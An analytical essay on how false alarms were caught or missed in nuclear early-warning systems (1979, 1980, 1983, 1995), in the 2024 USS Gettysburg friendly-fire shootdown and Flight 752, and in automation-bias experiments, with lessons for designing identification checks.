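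A state can instead plan to launch under attack, after the first warheads explode but before the rest arrive, or to absorb the whole attack and retaliate with whatever survives. Both plans put more of its weapons at risk but make a false alarm far less dangerous, because the state waits for explosions, which a satellite error does not cause. These terms do not have fixed meanings, however. American plans of the late 1970s included an option called "launch under attack". Bruce Blair, an analyst cited by the National Security Archive, thought this option weakened an older safeguard, the need to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

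The five best-documented alarms tested these arrangements in different ways:

| Alarm | Cause | Minutes | Evidence against an attack | Steps taken meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, November 9, 1979 | Test scenario on live displays | 6 to 8 | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off |
| United States, June 3, 1980 | Faulty chip | 33 | Sensors detected nothing, and screens disagreed | Bomber crews started engines, and one airborne command post took off |
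| United States, June 6, 1980 | Same chip | 17 | Sensors detected nothing | Bomber crews started engines |
| Soviet Union, September 26, 1983 | Probably sunlight on clouds | Up to about 15 until radar could confirm | Attack implausibly small, then no radar tracks | None reported |
| Russia, January 25, 1995 | Norwegian research rocket | About 10 | No launches from American silos | President Yeltsin activated a mobile command system |

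### A test on live screens, 1979

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. A test scenario had reached the live warning system. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, and Forden and colleagues give a similar account. But NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that four months of official investigation had failed to reproduce the fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

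Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) encloses a memorandum in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter. Officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received data directly from the sensors, so they noticed inconsistencies within 60 seconds. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars showed no missiles. Brown wrote that officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

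By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Accounts differ on what happened to the nuclear forces. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, while Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* describes a "low level alert" at missile bases. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for nuclear forces. Brown had the best access to the records, but he also had reason to reassure the president.

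### A fault in the line check, 1980

The alarms of June 1980 came from a message that NORAD continually sent to the other posts to show that the lines were working. The message had the format of an attack report, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. A faulty chip in the device that assembled it randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and stayed clear, and NORAD could not see what it was sending out.

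*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the night of June 3 from declassified records. At 2:25 a.m. the Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. According to Hart and Goldwater, the command telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. At 2:27 the duty controller ordered bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines. NORAD declared all clear at 2:28. The display then stopped showing missiles, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard.

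At 2:31 the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At 2:37 the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles from submarines, and two minutes later the Pentagon duty officer convened a display conference. A screen, probably the Pentagon's, then showed 220 missiles as having already landed. NORAD judged the information false at 2:40, but at 2:49 the duty officer raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference, which led the Pacific Command to launch its own airborne command post. The alarm ended at 2:58.

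Hart and Goldwater report that every post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern that a real attack would produce, and the posts were receiving different numbers. They explain the second conference, which led another aircraft to take off, as a way to end the incident and make sure everybody knew that there was no threat. Podvig calls this "way too generous" and thinks that the officers were following their checklists, which had no instructions for a display that nobody trusted. His reading fits the timeline better, since NORAD had judged the warning false nine minutes before the second conference.

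The false numbers may also have come close to reaching the president. In Gates's account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before calling Carter. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive placed this exchange in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980, and the hour matches that day's alarm. If Kimball is right, Brzezinski learned that the numbers were wrong well after the command posts had stopped believing them.

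The fault had already appeared on May 28, when one display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and another showed 9,000, but nobody raised an alert. After June 3, NORAD installed software to catch the error, then ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce it. The error came back on June 6, and the software failed to stop it. Two minutes later, bomber crews started their engines again. The display conference ended after four minutes, but the Strategic Air Command kept its alert going until the seventeenth minute.

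Hart and Goldwater defend the order to start engines as prudent. Bombers on the ground had only a few minutes to escape a real attack, and crews could shut the engines down again. Podvig largely accepts this argument for June 3, but not for June 6, when everyone knew that the system was producing errors.

After the false warnings of June 1980, the Air Force changed the rule that required the duty officer to alert the crews at any indication of attack. According to *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper from July 1980, the Strategic Air Command would now wait until NORAD expressed enough confidence in the warning or until direct sensor data arrived. This required check was a deliberate delay, but it added little time because the sensor data were already available at the same post. NORAD also stopped using the attack format to test its lines.

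### Five missiles, 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new Oko satellites. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes Petrov as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning the warning system and worked shifts in the bunker to stay familiar with the system. The military had put Oko into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready.

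The satellites took turns watching American missile fields from high above northern Europe. They viewed the fields at a grazing angle, near the edge of the earth's disc, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. At that angle, reflected sunlight normally crosses a long stretch of absorbing air before it reaches the satellite. That night, the satellite Cosmos 1382, the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana and the sun lay on one line. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite from above most of the air that would have dimmed it. They inferred this from the geometry, and it fits the Soviet decision the next year to keep a second satellite watching from another angle, because sunlight is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both at once.

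The system reported one launch, then a second, and eventually five, as more clouds reflected sunlight. All five reports came from the same satellite and probably had the same cause, so the later ones did little to confirm the first, although a rising count can feel like growing confirmation.

Petrov doubted the alarm because he believed that the United States would begin a war only with a massive strike, not with five missiles, and because he distrusted the satellites. Ground radars would detect missiles only about 15 minutes before impact, roughly halfway through the flight, so he had to judge the alarm without them. He reported to his superiors that it was false. The radars later showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. Investigators later examined Petrov's conduct, and he believed that they wanted a scapegoat for faults in a system that the military had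 rushed into service.

Podvig doubts that Petrov's report was the last barrier before a Soviet launch. Popular accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war depend on that assumption. Once the computer classed a signal as a launch, it automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command. Three command centres stood above Petrov's: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig also argues that the Soviet Union planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on its own soil, not to launch on warning, and that an uncorrected alarm could at most have produced a preliminary command to prepare the forces.

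Forden and colleagues, Podvig among them, wrote that the arrangements for authorising a launch in 1983 were unclear, so some uncertainty remains. But Podvig's argument about the structure is persuasive. Soviet leaders also had little reason to fire over five reported missiles. In *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, Podvig (2002) judges that the system could detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect single launches.

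Petrov's judgement still mattered despite the extra layers. Until radar data was available, the officers above him had the same satellite data and knew less about its faults, and they seem to have been telephoning him for information. If he had reported that the attack was real, the preliminary command might have followed. The Soviet leadership already feared that a NATO exercise planned for that autumn was cover for an invasion. Podvig praises Petrov's decision but concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if he had decided differently.

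### A rocket from Norway, 1995

On January 25, 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket rising from an island off Norway. It was a Black Brant XII, which NASA and Norwegian scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Researchers often fired rockets from the island, but this one had an unusual combination of stages. On radar, its fourth stage had the speed and height of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile, and its spent third stage trailed behind like a Trident's discarded first stage. The nosecone also came off at about the same height as a Trident's.

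The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it was crossing the path that missiles from American silos would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion there could have blinded the radars just before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin helped assess the alarm and, according to Kimball, activated a mobile command system. The Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about 10 minutes, until it was near its highest point, and then ended the alert.

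Russia never released the official details, so explanations of how the 1995 warning was recognized as false are partly inference. Forden and colleagues point to the Oko satellites, which were watching the American missile fields and would have shown any launch within minutes. An explosion to blind the radars made little sense without an attack to follow it, so the satellites were probably the main reassurance, even though the same system had raised the false alarm in 1983.

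However, the Russians could not rule out an attack from submarines. A Trident missile fired from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than 10 minutes after the radars first detected it, and the Russians watched the rocket for about that long. They were right to wait, but if the rocket had been the start of a submarine attack, they might have had no time left to respond.

### How the errors came to light

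In both 1979 and 1980, the fault lay between the sensors and the officers' screens. Having two kinds of sensor would not have protected against this if all their data had passed through the faulty equipment. Officers found the errors because some data reached them by a separate route, and they could compare it with NORAD's processed version. A warning system therefore needs independent paths to the decision-maker as well as independent sensors, for the reasons given in the earlier calculations on shared errors.

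Telephoning the source was another separate way to check a warning. *Defensive Watch*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes this as standard practice in the 1980s. Whenever the system detected a launch, NORAD's command director immediately contacted the sensor sites while the Pentagon set up a display conference. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that radar sites confirmed they saw no attack during the 1979 alarm. After June 1980, the command posts kept voice circuits constantly open so they could compare displays quickly.

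These calls work only if the person who answers knows where the number on the screen came from. On June 3 NORAD could say its sensors had detected nothing but could not explain the other posts' displays. Podvig suggests that a call might not resolve an alarm raised by an AI-generated assessment if NORAD's staff did not know how the software had produced that assessment. The caller would still need to ask whether the satellites and radars had detected anything.

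Asking whether an attack made sense was the fastest check, and in 1983 it was the main one available in time. It worked well against warnings that showed random numbers or only five missiles. It was much weaker against the 1979 test scenario, which was designed to look like a Soviet attack. The check also depends on beliefs about the enemy. Soviet leaders feared a strike aimed at killing them and cutting their communications, and such a strike might begin with only a few missiles. An officer who always dismissed warnings of five missiles would dismiss that attack too. Hart and Goldwater similarly ask whether the officers who handled stray data so well in June 1980 could have recognised a real attack that began with stray data.

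Readiness steps reduced the pressure to decide, since bombers that can escape do not have to be used at once. But these steps could also alarm the other side. After the 1979 incident, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their warning systems and respond with an alert of their own. An official would not rule out such a chain reaction and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

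### Does survival show that the checks worked?

After the 1979 alarm, Defense Secretary Brown told President Carter that "the system corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded in 1980 that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly recognized the machines' errors. Russian experts said much the same about the 1995 alarm, but some Western analysts saw it as a possible failure of command and control.

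The political scientist Scott Sagan challenges the optimistic reading in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compares high reliability theory with normal accidents theory, both of which came up in the dispute over the *Vincennes*, by testing them against the history of American nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argues that the good outcomes depended partly on circumstances and that the false warnings were symptoms of deeper faults in the design of the command system. In his view, officials avoided that conclusion by blaming a cheap chip or a careless individual.

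*Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise on March 15, 1980, and that the possible path of one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Eleven weeks later, the faulty chip put false submarine missiles on the screens. If the two events had happened on the same night, the satellites would have shown real launches, and the officers would have lost their best reason to doubt the warning. They might still have noticed that the numbers did not match.

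The documents also support Sagan's doubts about learning. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for tests before November 1979, and officials had refused for lack of funds. After the November failure, Brown assured Carter that new rules had eliminated the possibility of a similar incident. Seven months later a different fault put false missiles on the screens again, and after the first repair failed, it happened a third time. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) judged that the November and June failures had been preventable. NORAD never got the suspected chip to fail again under test, which surprised Carter. In 1985 GAO told Congress that false events were still occurring.

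NORAD did learn some lessons. It built the separate test facility, and no fighters took off in June 1980. Blair found that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not trigger further alert measures. The organisation may have learned to contain its errors without being able to prevent them, or officers may have become used to false alarms. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained in 1979 of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown promised to make sure that repeated false alarms did not cause "a real alarm to be ignored".

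The absence of a war says surprisingly little about how safe the checks were. Suppose that each of the five alarms had a 13% chance of ending in a nuclear launch. The chance of surviving all five would have been

0.87 × 0.87 × 0.87 × 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.498

or about even. If the risk had been 1% each time, the chance would have been 95%. Five survivals therefore favour the safer system over the far more dangerous one by only about two to one. The thousands of routine display conferences add little, because they tested only the first stage of the process. Nor could anybody have compiled a calm record of the alarms if one of them had ended in a large nuclear war.

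The way each false alarm was resolved is better evidence than its good outcome. In November 1979, direct sensor data exposed the error within a minute, and probably would have done so in a crisis too, provided no real launch coincided with the alarm. The Soviet and Russian cases are less reassuring. In 1983, the first assessment came before radar could have detected any missiles, and it depended on one officer's beliefs about American strategy. In 1995, the satellites happened to be working well. By 2000, most of them had failed or were drifting out of control, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the rest could watch the American missile fields for at most 17 hours a day. Forden and colleagues warned that if the same rocket had been launched then, Russia's leaders would have had far less evidence that it was harmless.

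## What happens when the equipment used for checking is faulty?

In the nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers caught the errors because sensor data also reached them by a separate route that worked. In the Red Sea in December 2024, the crew of the American cruiser *Gettysburg* had several ways to recognise a friendly jet, but most were impaired on the same night. At 23:25 GMT on December 21 (December 22 locally), the cruiser fired a missile at an F/A-18 that was about to land on the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The two aviators ejected just before it struck. About a minute later the cruiser fired at another F/A-18 and narrowly missed.

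The crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking ships in the area. Such missiles were a real danger that night. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes an official saying the carrier's strike group had shot down two of them and two attack drones. The Navy heavily redacted the investigation it published in December 2025, so parts of the story are still missing.

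### Which channels worked

The cruiser should have had several ways to identify a returning jet. The jet's IFF transponder answers queries in Mode 5, an encrypted military mode newer than the Mode 4 that performed badly in 2003. The jet also reports its position and identity automatically over a data network called Link 16. The cruiser's radar tracks it, as does the radar of an E-2D Hawkeye, an aircraft that monitors the airspace for the whole group. People can also talk by radio. The table combines details from TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) and Air Force Times.

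| Channel | Condition that night | What the crew on watch knew |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Intermittent faults: replies were out of date, missing or not matched to a track | Believed it was working |
| Link 16 | Out from about 18:00 to just after 21:00 GMT, and unreliable for weeks | Believed it was working |
| Ship's radar | Reduced coverage during a helicopter landing, until shortly before the shots | Not public |
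| E-2D radar aircraft | Radar trouble | Not public |
| Voice radio | In use, but people missed, ignored or did not acknowledge some calls | Not public |

As a result, the jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown".

The watch had changed while the jets were on their way back. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning. Several other crew members told investigators that it had failed frequently, but nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command.

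The crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. This made the faults more dangerous, because an unknown contact is almost certainly a threat if no friendly aircraft are in the air. The belief stemmed from the ship's limited involvement with the strike group. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen. Members of the watch did not understand when or how the jets would return. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the cruiser, did know that commanders had reassigned some of the strike jets to defend against drones and missiles, and he had called his superiors to express concern.

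### How a silent check misleads

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of this kind, describes a further safeguard in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Before any missile launch, the ship's Aegis combat system automatically sends a Mode 5 query, and it will not fire at a target that returns a valid answer. If the equipment loses the answer, the system can't tell a friendly jet from a cruise missile and permits the launch.

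The earlier worked example gives a sense of how much this matters. There, a classifier raised four false alarms for every 0.99 correct ones. Suppose the crew follows each alarm with an IFF query. Threats never answer, and 95% of friends do if the equipment is working. Silence then leaves 0.2 friends and 0.99 threats, so 83% of the silent contacts are hostile. Now suppose the equipment is down a fifth of the time and nobody knows when. The share of friends that stay silent becomes

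(0.8 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.24

and only 51% of the silent contacts are hostile. If the equipment is down altogether, the figure is 20%, the same as with no check at all. A crew that believes the equipment is healthy will still act as if it were 83%.

Waiting longer for a dead check does not help either, because friends and threats alike stay silent.

Several channels protect a crew only if they fail separately, and Eyer's account suggests that these did not. He writes that one Aegis program, which carried information to the decision-makers, tended to get stuck on three kinds of message: IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic warfare reports, which identify aircraft by their radar emissions. In his telling, one operator recognised the jet from its emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report never got through. Another operator had earlier received a valid IFF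 reply. The cruiser then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter, and when the jet reappeared, somebody labelled it an incoming missile.

Eyer wrote this before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed sources, so the details are uncertain. He also mentions a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16 at all, which would be a different fault. But the official findings support his general account. Investigators listed the ship's IFF and its Link 16 position reports among its deficiencies, and a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. If Eyer is right about the shared program, a coded reply, a position report and a radar emission were physically independent evidence until the ship's computers processed them.

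### Were the faults to blame?

Navy investigators put most of the blame on people. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites a lack of cohesion, joint training and "forceful backup" (roughly, crew members speaking up and insisting), and does not mention equipment. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the finding that people across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident".

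Eyer objects that the Navy habitually blames individual captains and does not address wider problems. He says the ship's software had serious faults when it was delivered, and nobody had disclosed them to the crew.

The investigators held that the captain could have understood the ship's deficiencies and made up for them. Their case is strong for the IFF failures, which had happened repeatedly on the ship. A captain can at least make sure that each new watch knows what is broken. The case is weaker for hidden software faults, because a crew cannot allow for a defect it cannot detect, though it can still ask for evidence that does not pass through the software.

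Such evidence was available by voice. According to Eyer, people on the carrier knew that the jet was friendly, and one of them said so on the air defence radio circuit, but not persistently or forcefully enough for the warning to register. A short delay on the *Gettysburg* could have saved the jet if someone had used it to ask the carrier whether any aircraft were still coming in to land. The published accounts do not establish how many seconds the crew had, but the investigators thought there was enough time. Watching the same screen for an IFF reply would probably not have helped.

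### Stopping after the first missile

The strike group's commanders had another chance to intervene after the cruiser fired its first missile. At 23:25 the group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that the screen had earlier shown as a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," and word spread that the cruiser might be firing on its own side. But the battle watch captain, who monitored the battle for the strike group's admiral, gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to an Air Force Times report on the investigation.

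The cruiser fired again about a minute into that silence. It also targeted a third friendly jet but did not shoot, for reasons that are not public. Investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot.

The *Gettysburg* was free to fire during these five minutes, whereas a deliberate delay would have made it wait. Eyer explains that the strike group used "command by negation", in which subordinates act on their own authority unless a senior officer overrules them. This is much like automatic mode with officers in place of the computer, because firing goes ahead unless someone stops it. It lets a cruiser respond to a missile within seconds, but it protects friendly aircraft only if a senior officer intervenes quickly.

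A pause before firing would not have made it possible to stop once firing had begun. That requires someone who knows they are authorised to give the order, a radio circuit on which the crew will hear it, and a crew that obeys at once. The calls for a cease-fire that night went unheard or unheeded, so even a prompt order might have failed without a better circuit. In American air defence, "cease fire" prevents further shots but lets missiles already in flight continue, while "hold fire" also tells the crew to stop those missiles if it can.

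It is unclear whether anyone stopped the second missile. AP (2025) reports that the cruiser stopped it shortly before impact. The jet's crew described watching the missile's motor burn out, feeling their aircraft shake as the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind them, and seeing it explode in the water. Both accounts could be true if the cruiser sent a command that disabled the missile late in its flight, but the jet may equally have escaped because the pilot accelerated, or by luck.

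A quick order to stop firing is risky when real missiles are arriving. The strike group had just fought off four weapons, and a general cease-fire could have let a fifth through. An order to break off from one track exposes the ships much less. The first mistake also gave good reason to doubt the second identification, because the same crew had made both within about a minute, using the same faulty equipment. After one confirmed error of this kind, every other supposed missile with no IFF reply should be checked again.

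### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people aboard. The weapon was a Tor-M1, a mobile missile system operated by the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, according to Janes. Iran had put its air defences on higher alert that night and, to protect airliners, had barred flights from starting their engines until the military identified and cleared them. Flight 752 asked for clearance, and the air defence coordination centre granted it about 20 minutes before the shootdown.

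The centre therefore knew about the flight. FlightGlobal adds that the military had received the flight plan and that a joint civil and military centre was getting civilian radar data. The Tor's crew needed that information because its own picture of the sky was wrong.

Iran's Civil Aviation Organization's *PS752 Accident Investigation Factual Report* (2020) explains how. After the unit moved to a new position, its crew failed to realign the system with north, which rotated everything on the display by 107 degrees. The aircraft was really on a bearing of 143 degrees, to the south-east of the unit. The operator saw it at

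143 + 107 = 250 degrees

which is roughly west-south-west. An airliner climbing away from the airport on its normal route looked like something approaching Tehran from another direction.

The operator detected it at 02:43:56 GMT. Twenty-five seconds later the operator tried to report the target to the coordination centre, but the message did not get through. The rules covered this situation: an operator who could not reach the centre and had received no order to fire was not allowed to fire. The operator launched a missile anyway, 20 seconds after trying to make the report. It detonated near the aircraft 18 seconds later. (Iranian investigators allow for errors of about three seconds in these times.)

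Nothing was checked during those 20 seconds, because the centre had not received the message. It is unclear whether the operator knew that the message had failed. An automatic acknowledgement would have shown whether the centre had received the message but not yet decided, or had never received it. In the latter case, waiting was pointless and the rule against firing applied.

Under the Iranian rule, a unit that heard nothing from the centre was supposed to hold its fire. This was the safer default, but nothing in the launcher enforced it. The computer does enforce the Aegis safeguard that Eyer describes, but that safeguard allows the shot if nobody intervenes. A launcher that stayed locked until the centre sent permission would have protected Flight 752. It would also have let an attacker disarm the unit by jamming its communications, so commanders have to weigh that danger against the number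 of airliners nearby.

The operator fired again 30 seconds after the first launch because the target was still on its course. Iranian investigators thought the first missile had most probably caused the damage, so a stop order after it hit might not have saved the aircraft. Also, only 18 seconds passed between launch and detonation, and there was no working link to the centre. On the *Gettysburg*, by contrast, a stop order in the first minute could have spared another crew.

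Canadian investigators doubted that one crew's error was a sufficient explanation. *Command and Control Failures*, part of the report by Canada's Forensic Team, argues that the unit's immediate commanders should have noticed such a large misalignment, which later Iranian findings put at 105 degrees. It also infers that the unit had very likely been in contact with its commanders about earlier departures from the same airport. If so, those flights may also have appeared in the wrong places, and comparing their positions with civilian radar could have revealed the error before Flight 752 took off.

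This argument is plausible but incomplete. *Operator Action #1*, another part of the Canadian report, acknowledges that Iran did not provide enough information to establish whether the unit belonged to a larger battery or where the coordination centre stood in the chain of command. Iranian investigators had access to the people and records, but they worked for the state whose forces had fired. Neither report fully explains why the message failed.

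### Friendly-fire losses in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States has lost at least four fighter jets to apparent friendly fire in its war with Iran, according to Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*. Three F-15Es went down over Kuwait on March 2, 2026, and all six crew members survived. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM blamed Kuwaiti air defences, which were facing Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Later press reports, summarised in Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, suggest that a single Kuwaiti fighter fired three missiles, but officials had not confirmed this. In September, Congressional Research Service data listed all three jets as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*. On December 4, an American F-16 crashed near the Strait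 of Hormuz. Two days later the military attributed the pilot's ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", a preliminary finding quoted by Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*. An unnamed official confirmed that American forces had fired on the jet, but it was unclear whether they had hit it. The military has not explained how the targets were identified in either case, whether IFF was working, or how much time there was to check. No published evidence connects either event to AI.

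### What a check must report about itself

A crew deciding whether to wait needs to know whether the checking equipment still works. They can't tell this from a "no reply" result, which could mean that the contact stayed silent, the query was never sent, or the ship's software lost the answer. Only the contact's silence is evidence of a threat, and it is weak evidence. An identification friend or foe (IFF) display should therefore be able to show "check unavailable" as a separate result, and the firing software should not treat that result as silence from the contact.

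The display also needs to show three other things about each check:

- the age of its latest data, since some of the *Gettysburg*'s IFF replies were out of date
- the part of the sky it currently covers, since a radar can be healthy but partly switched off
- the equipment it shares with other checks, so that a fault in one program casts doubt on everything that passes through it

Equipment cannot always detect its own faults. The Tor's radar may have passed every internal test while misaligned by 107 degrees. A better test uses something whose identity and position the crew already knows from another source. The *Gettysburg* could query jets that the carrier had confirmed by radio, and the Tor's crew could compare an airliner's position with civilian radar. If working IFF gets answers from 95% of friends, two known friends in a row will both fail to answer only once in 400 tries, so a total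 failure shows up quickly. An intermittent fault takes longer to find. If the system is down a fifth of the time, about 2.4 of every ten known friends will fail to answer, compared with 0.5 normally.

The same test works for learned classifiers, which can be wrong without any technical fault. A classifier that starts labelling known friendly aircraft as missiles has failed for practical purposes, whatever its confidence score.

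The result then has to reach whoever is on watch. The previous shift's knowledge of a fault does not protect the next shift unless the fault stays on the screen or forms part of the handover. The result should also reach the senior officer who can order a halt, so that he or she expects mistaken identifications and is ready to intervene.

Finally, commanders need a rule for what to do when a check is not working. Forbidding all fire would have left the *Gettysburg* defenceless through weeks of intermittent IFF trouble, in waters where the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times. Carrying on as normal led it to fire on its own side. Under a more workable rule, the crew would use another check that does not share the fault, such as a voice call to the carrier, with a time limit based on how close the contact has come. If no such check can be completed in time, the crew should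 decide without the pause and treat the missing IFF reply as no evidence either way.

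## Do people under time pressure follow wrong automated advice?

A crew that treats a missing IFF reply as no evidence either way has to set aside what its screen suggests, often within seconds. In experiments on this kind of task, many people follow wrong automated advice even when they can see a correct reading. It is less clear that time pressure causes this, because few studies compare hurried with unhurried decisions, and their results conflict.

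Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error caused by automation bias. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person fails to respond to a problem because the system did not flag it. A pause before firing can help only with commission errors, because in an omission error there is no alert to trigger the pause.

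### The founding experiments

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known test in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone, they had to press the right button. A gauge stayed in the red for only 10 seconds.

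Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Across 100 events, the aid did not announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet students with the aid underestimated its reliability, guessing on average that it announced events and gave correct instructions about 81% to 82% of the time, when the true figure for each was 94%.

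Even so, the aid improved their overall score. Students with it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The totals break down as follows:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students therefore gained about 11 correct responses from the aid and lost about six. A student who always followed the aid would have scored 88, so the group did almost no better than the aid alone. If they had kept the gain on the 88 events where the aid was right and matched the unaided group on the other 12, they would have scored about 95.

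Such an aid can raise scores and still do more harm than good. That would be the case if a mistake on one of the 12 events were more than 1.8 times as harmful as a routine mistake. In air defence, the events that the software gets wrong may include an airliner labelled as an attacker.

Professional pilots have also acted on false automated warnings. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that leaving the engine running would have been safer. In another team's experiment, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment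 shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots using paper checklists.

Skitka's group then tested whether a second person would help, using 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. The pairs followed about as many wrong instructions as the students working alone, and overlooked about as many of the events that the aid missed. The second student also had arithmetic problems to solve, which probably reduced any benefit, but real crew members have other duties too. Explaining both errors to students beforehand cut the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not help them notice more of the events that the aid missed.

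### Attention and workload

In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that omission and commission errors both depend on how people divide their attention. An operator with several tasks cannot watch everything, and if an aid usually catches gauge faults, the gauges seem the safest thing to neglect. If the aid misses a fault, the operator may miss it too because they are not watching the gauges. If the aid gives a wrong instruction, the operator may not check the gauge that contradicts it, may look without taking in the reading, or may see the reading and dismiss it. A heavier workload makes these errors more likely. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are also vulnerable and that simple practice does not fix the problem.

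One of Skitka's results fits this account less well. If students with the aid had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick task, they should have done better at that task. Their performance was not significantly better, and they reported working as hard as the others. Some of them may have felt less responsible for the gauges. Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

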